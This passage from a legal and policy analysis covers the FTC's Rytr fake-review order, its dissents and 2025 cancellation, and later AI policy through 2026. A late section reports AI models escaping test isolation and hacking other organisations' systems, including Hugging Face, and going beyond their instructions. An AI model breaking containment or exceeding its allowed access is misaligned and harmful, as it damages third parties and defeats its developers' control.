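Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, dealt mainly with the second charge. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she argued that the FTC had only speculated about injury. She said it had assumed that users posted drafts unchanged, although Rytr offered up to three versions to compare, a feature of little use to someone posting without reading. But she conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

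Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC did not strictly need proof that any review had been posted. People who generate tens of thousands of reviews presumably intend to use them. That inference is reasonable, but evidence of even a few posted reviews would have made the case much stronger, and it is surprising that the FTC went ahead without it.

Holyoak's second argument was that the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. She said it saved time and might have led customers to post honest reviews they would not otherwise have written, which would help other shoppers. She argued that even invented details could be useful. Someone who reads in a draft that a dog shampoo reduced shedding may remember that their own dog now sheds more, and correct the draft. This example shows that the tool had some legitimate use, but it does not account for the subscriber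 who generated 83,000 reviews. Neither side tried to estimate how common each kind of use was, although the unfairness charge depended on that comparison.

She also thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because it covered every dedicated review service the company might offer, including one that asked customers about their actual experiences.

Her broadest objection was that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies watch settlements and change their behaviour out of fear. She did not mention model deletion, but the same objection could apply to it, since the FTC had also established it through settlements.

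### Public comments and the final order

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, asked the FTC to withdraw the order. SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) supported the other four cases in the sweep and mostly repeated the dissenters' arguments about Rytr. It also addressed an example from Khan, who had said that a means and instrumentalities rule could reach the developer of a tool designed to make deepfakes of tax officials, if the developer knew or should have known that scammers would use it. SIIA pointed out that such a tool is built to deceive and Rytr's was not. It also asked how the review tool differed from Rytr's email tool, which could produce a fake review just as easily.

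Paul Lekas, who signed the letter, wrote in a post for SIIA that he had asked ChatGPT for five fictional reviews of a jeans seller. It invented details about fit, durability and fast shipping that he had not supplied. If the ability to invent a review made Rytr's tool unlawful, ChatGPT would be unlawful too. The test also suggests that the ban would do little to reduce fake reviews, since people could get them elsewhere. But Lekas asked for fiction, while Rytr had built and marketed a separate product for reviews and testimonials.

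Consumer groups supported the FTC. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that Rytr's customers did not have to enter anything about their experience with a product to generate a review. Consumer Reports (2024) said the tool would likely be used to produce misleading and fraudulent reviews and that the resulting injury was foreseeable. This argument is stronger than the claim that no review had been proved false, because it concerns how the tool worked rather than what a particular customer did with it.

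On 16 December 2024 the commissioners approved the order without changes, again by 3-2. The FTC (2024) replied to comments from SIIA, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group TechNet that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts". It said it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law, and pointed to the minimal input, the unlimited output and the heavy users. It did not answer the argument about knowledge. The reply makes the breadth of the ban harder to defend, because if the problem was unlimited output from minimal input, the FTC could have required Rytr to cap the number of reviews and ask for real details.

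The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups had suggested a similar duty to restrict bulk generation, but in addition to the ban. The FTC replied that the ban was broad enough. It also rejected a request from the Center for AI and Digital Policy to make Rytr keep records on its model's training data, saying this would go beyond the scope of the case.

### The cancellation

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July. Under the plan, the FTC was to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes a similar instruction to review investigations begun under the Biden administration.

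The FTC set aside the Rytr order by a 2-0 vote on 22 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat commission at the time.

The FTC Act lets the commission reopen an order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The commissioners relied on the public interest, so they did not have to cite any new fact or court decision. Normally the FTC must first notify the company of the proposed change and give it thirty days to respond. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived its right to notice and a response, so nobody with a formal role in the case argued for keeping the order.

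The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* takes most of its legal reasoning from the two dissents and adds a connection to the AI Action Plan. The commissioners reasoned that Rytr had not broken the law, so the original order gave consumers no benefit and therefore placed an undue burden on AI innovation. They gave no evidence that the original order had cost Rytr much or discouraged any other developer. Their argument depends on its first step, because if the original complaint was sound, the original order did have a benefit, and the commissioners would have had to weigh it against the burden.

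They also clarified the means and instrumentalities theory, which Ferguson's dissent had left ambiguous. They recognised three situations in which it may apply, the third being when a supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use its product to break Section 5. They faulted the complaint for not alleging "actual or constructive knowledge", the latter meaning that a company should have known. An AI company that ignores obvious signs of fraud by its customers could therefore still be liable under the FTC's current reading of the law.

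The commissioners were less careful with the complaint itself. They wrote that it acknowledged a legitimate use for the tool, "creating an editable first draft of a review", and cited its seventh paragraph. That paragraph says only that Rytr's service quickly generates detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort from the user, which the FTC had meant as a description of the danger. Ferguson had made the argument about first drafts in his dissent. The commissioners also referred to users who generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, but left out the accounts that generated tens of thousands. Correcting these mistakes would not fix the deception charge, which lacked an allegation of knowledge, but they make the rejection of the unfairness charge less convincing.

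No court has ruled on the Rytr complaint or its cancellation. Three commissioners thought the facts showed a violation, and two later commissioners disagreed after applying the same statute to the same complaint. The 2025 decision is good evidence of which cases the current FTC will avoid, as is a statement by Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection. According to the FTC, he objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", and said the agency would target fraud and "tangible consumer harm". A future majority could still return to the earlier view.

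The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) said the tool helped people produce fake reviews on a large scale. Ben Winters, who had defended model deletion and by then worked for the federation, said the decision "puts tech company profits over people". The statement does not answer the legal objection about knowledge, but its concern about scale is fair, and the commissioners barely discussed it.

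The FTC can still act against businesses that post fake reviews, and Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the cancellation as a move towards pursuing them instead of the toolmaker. That approach puts responsibility on the deceivers, but it also gives the FTC more work, since it must find many separate posters, some of them anonymous, whereas an order against a supplier could cut off a tool they all used.

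## FTC policy on AI under new leadership, 2025 to 2026

### Control of the commission

President Trump largely created the two-member commission that cancelled the Rytr order. In 2025 he made Ferguson chairman in place of Khan, and in March he fired the two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Bedoya, who had defended the FTC's earlier AI orders. Their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to the dismissal letters quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

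Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, though Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July 2025, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office until it could hear the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The Court ruled against her 6-3 on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had specifically protected FTC commissioners.

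The FTC typically had three commissioners from the president's party and two from the other. The minority usually lost contested votes but could publish dissents. Those Ferguson and Holyoak wrote in the Rytr case became the agency's position fifteen months later. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it had no Democratic commissioner to dissent. In November 2026, Trump nominated Mufarrige, the consumer protection director, to be a commissioner (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*).

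Wiseman was still associate director for privacy in January 2026, after the change of leadership, when he spoke at an event held by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. According to IAPP's *FTC shares insight into its children's privacy priorities*, he spoke mostly about children. He said the FTC would concentrate on enforcing its amended COPPA rule, which requires companies to get a parent's separate consent before sharing a child's data with third parties. His division would also help enforce the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes of people who have not consented. He advised companies to read the FTC's recent complaints and orders because "they really do signal the commissioners' priorities at the time". That also applies to the orders of 2023 and 2024, and is a reason not to treat them as Wiseman's own policy.

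### Mufarrige's account of the new approach

In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025) explained how the agency now understood its powers, though he noted that the views were his own. He accused the previous commission of behaving like "a roving legislature" and treating the FTC Act as a general privacy law, which Congress has never passed. In his view, it had asserted consumer rights that no statute granted and applied the unfairness test without properly weighing injury against benefits.

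He wanted the FTC to concentrate on narrower statutes such as COPPA and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and to use Section 5 only where a company had undermined consumers' choices or where empirical evidence satisfied the unfairness test. His staff were working with the agency's economists on evidence of financial injury. Where there was evidence, they would also consider other harms in areas such as children's privacy, precise location data and intimate images.

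Mufarrige also wanted the FTC to count the benefits of sharing data, and he cited an estimate that ten digital services are worth $1.29 trillion a year to American consumers. Because the estimate covers whole services, it does not show how much consumers would lose if one company stopped one practice, which is the loss that matters under the unfairness test.

Under this standard, the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases would pass as protecting consumers' choices, because both companies had misled people about their data. The Rite Aid case would be harder to justify, because the FTC had plenty of evidence of injury but had barely considered the system's benefits.

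Mufarrige and his predecessors disagreed most about consent. In a footnote he rejected *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 Stanford Law Review article by Khan and co-authors that calls for "reinvigorating 'unfairness' to rein in data abuses". Wiseman had made a related argument in 2024, saying that few people can read the privacy policies they supposedly agree to. If that is true, a regulator that only checks whether companies keep their promises will let them do almost anything they disclose. The unfairness test lets the FTC object to a practice even when the company has disclosed it.

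Mufarrige agreed that some privacy notices are vague, hidden or overwhelming, and said the FTC would investigate companies that prevented people from making a meaningful choice. But he denied that settlements about notice and choice could turn Section 5 into a broader privacy law. He also argued that people can reasonably choose without full information. He said he does not know exactly how his car's suspension works and that knowing would not change whether he bought the car, whereas hiding a safety defect would harm him. The comparison works for details that buyers would ignore, but it is less helpful for face recognition in a pharmacy, which Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about and many might care about.

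Mufarrige promised to regulate AI lightly while pursuing fraud and false claims. He said the agency had closed all the AI-related rulemakings begun under Biden, including the 2022 proposal on commercial surveillance. He said it would enforce existing law and not legislate "through settlement, blog post, or policy statement".

### Cases that continued

The FTC continued to sue companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Mufarrige gave two examples from 2025. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was nearly 99 percent accurate, but by his account it did no better than a coin flip. The FTC's order requires the company to have evidence for its claims about detection. Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives and, combined with its other services, earn business owners large sums. The FTC sued in August 2025,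 alleging that customers did not make the promised profits or even recover what they had paid.

Both are ordinary deception cases, like most of Operation AI Comply. The FTC could test Workado's claim by measuring accuracy, without needing a theory about what customers might do with the product. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service they said used AI.

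Privacy enforcement continued, with more emphasis on children. Mufarrige said that in the weeks before his speech, the FTC had acted against Disney, the toymaker Apitor and Pornhub's owner, Aylo, and had opened a study of companion chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that agency leaders stressed their move from novel Section 5 theories to established ones under statutes such as COPPA. But a training presentation, Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), found that the privacy objectives in the agency's new five-year plan largely matched its earlier priorities. In June 2026, Ferguson expected a surge of privacy cases later in the year, according to MLex's *Ferguson says FTC poised for jump in US privacy enforcement* (2026).

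### Model deletion after 2024

The status of algorithmic disgorgement is unclear. Mufarrige did not mention it in his speech, and the cancellation of the Rytr order is little evidence either way, because that order had no deletion clause. The review of past orders under the AI Action Plan would include those against Everalbum and Rite Aid. It is not established whether the agency has reopened any deletion order, or whether its privacy settlements of 2025 and 2026 require companies to delete models as well as data.

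The indirect evidence is mixed. Mufarrige cited the 2023 Ring case, which included a deletion clause, as an example of an invasion of private life. He did not criticise the case, but he was discussing Ring's conduct rather than the remedy. Several earlier deletion cases would also fit his principles because they involved broken promises or children's data, and a chairman appointed by Trump led the agency when it issued the first deletion order in 2019.

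On the other hand, the FTC gave up one way of putting model deletion on a clearer legal basis when it closed the commercial surveillance rulemaking. Mufarrige's insistence on weighing costs and benefits might also make the agency reluctant to destroy a valuable general model over a small amount of unlawful data, the outcome that most concerns Wilf-Townsend. It would be more willing to order the deletion of a narrow model built on children's data. This is a guess about how the commissioners would apply Mufarrige's reasoning to remedies, since he discussed only when to bring a case.

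### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

Ten months after Mufarrige's speech, the FTC proposed a policy statement. Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) published its proposal on 1 July 2026 after a 2-0 vote and asked for comments by the end of the month.

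Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell people, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and consumers rely on those claims. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving consumers. The FTC's examples include changing outputs to promote an ideology, respond to political or public pressure, or avoid liability under state law.

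The theory generally does not cover "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical shortcomings. A company can also protect itself by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what consumers expect.

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that it advertises as ranking job applicants only by their qualifications. The company then adjusts the rankings to reduce differences between racial groups because it fears a discrimination lawsuit. Under the proposal, the adjustment could be deceptive if the company did not disclose it, but probably not if the company explained it clearly to buyers. The proposal would generally not apply if the tool instead invented a degree for one applicant by mistake.

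Among state laws, the FTC mainly targeted Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The agency objected that the act could make AI companies liable for discrimination resulting from their customers' use of a system, and so push them to change the system's outputs. It argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. However, Inside Privacy cites a Colorado law enacted in May 2026 when describing the liability the FTC objected to, so the argument may still matter in Colorado.

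Critics objected mainly on free speech grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They wanted the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) argued that the agency had ignored Supreme Court decisions on speech in new media, including a ruling that video games have full First Amendment protection. He also complained that the proposal did not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer".

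The free speech objection is strongest where the company has promised nothing specific. If a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot but secretly programs it to favour one party, the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case over the advertisement. But if the agency infers a promise of objectivity from the sale of a useful chatbot, it will have to decide which answers are objective. Ferguson had himself warned in his Rytr dissent that the FTC's theory threatened free speech.

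Fentonmiller's complaint about evidence is also awkward for the agency. The FTC can prove deception without showing that anyone lost money, but Mufarrige had stressed that the hidden information must matter to the consumer's choice. Some users would presumably want to know about political steering, while others might not care or might prefer a system whose developer had reduced discriminatory results. The FTC would need evidence about what users expected.

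The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Mufarrige's criticism of legislating by policy statement. One defence is that the president had ordered the statement and the FTC sought comments before adopting it. But the new leadership evidently finds such statements useful too. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that the agency proposed another in August 2026, on companies that use personal data to set individual prices.

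At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### The investigation of AI developers

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after OpenAI failed to isolate them properly.

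Ferguson discussed responsibility for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that he thought it too early for new laws and wanted to use existing ones first. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this could help companies avoid blame. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story".

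Zweifel-Keegan infers from this that companies will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what the agent was allowed to do. The advice is sensible, but Ferguson's remark did not create a legal duty to keep such logs.

Ferguson's comparison is straightforward when an agent follows a harmful instruction, but less clear when the agent goes beyond its instructions, as some models apparently did in these incidents. The company may still be at fault for failing to test or contain the system, but that is a different argument from saying it told a tool to do something. The comparison also leaves open how to divide responsibility between an agent's developer and a business that uses the agent.

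Five days after the event, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue and also covered METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. As an evaluator, METR might simply have useful evidence, so its inclusion does not show that the FTC suspects it of breaking the law.

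On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could use the marketing material to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew internally, as it would in an ordinary deception case.

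On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors the same day. It had warned them that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

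Curi thought the FTC's conduct appeared to confirm the warning about scrutiny. The timing and the FTC's decision to confirm only Anthropic's name support that reading, but OpenAI had received a similar demand for documents. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which had recently announced that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. Because he holds that role and the president can now dismiss him at will, the FTC's investigation is difficult to separate from White House policy.

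The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint in the investigation or announced a further step since October.

### Whether this fits the Rytr dissent

Ferguson's main legal objection in the Rytr case was to holding a company liable for what its customers might do. In the 2026 incidents, the AI companies were running the tests themselves, so if OpenAI failed to contain its own models, the damage did not depend on a customer's actions. There is also more evidence of actual harm than there was in Rytr. A charge that a developer misled customers about its safeguards would resemble the DoNotPay case, which Ferguson supported.

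The proposed statement is also partly consistent with Ferguson's dissent in Rytr. The statement concerns how a company designs and describes its own product, and the FTC objected to Colorado's law for holding developers responsible for their customers' discrimination. Ferguson had objected to something similar in his dissent.

But in his dissent Ferguson also argued for leaving a young industry alone, writing that the FTC should give AI "the space to realize its full potential". Mufarrige later criticised rules that treat a new technology as guilty until proven innocent. By October 2026 Ferguson was among the officials arguing that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, according to Curi, and his agency was demanding documents about the safeguards of two leading developers. He may still have disliked new rules. In September he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for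 safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even so, a broad investigation can change how companies build their products before the FTC has shown that anyone broke the law, much as Holyoak had said of settlements.

To charge a developer with unfairness, the FTC would also have to explain how the hacking injured consumers, since the known victims included other technology companies. The agency protects small businesses as customers, as in the Air AI case, but Hugging Face was not complaining about something it had bought from OpenAI. The FTC could look for exposed personal data, or instead base its case on misleading statements about safety.

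An action against a developer for its own careless testing or false safety claims would therefore be compatible with Ferguson's legal reasoning in Rytr, though less so with his call for restraint. Charging a developer merely because a customer had used its model for hacking would be much closer to the theory he rejected, unless the FTC could show that the developer knew or had reason to know of the misuse.
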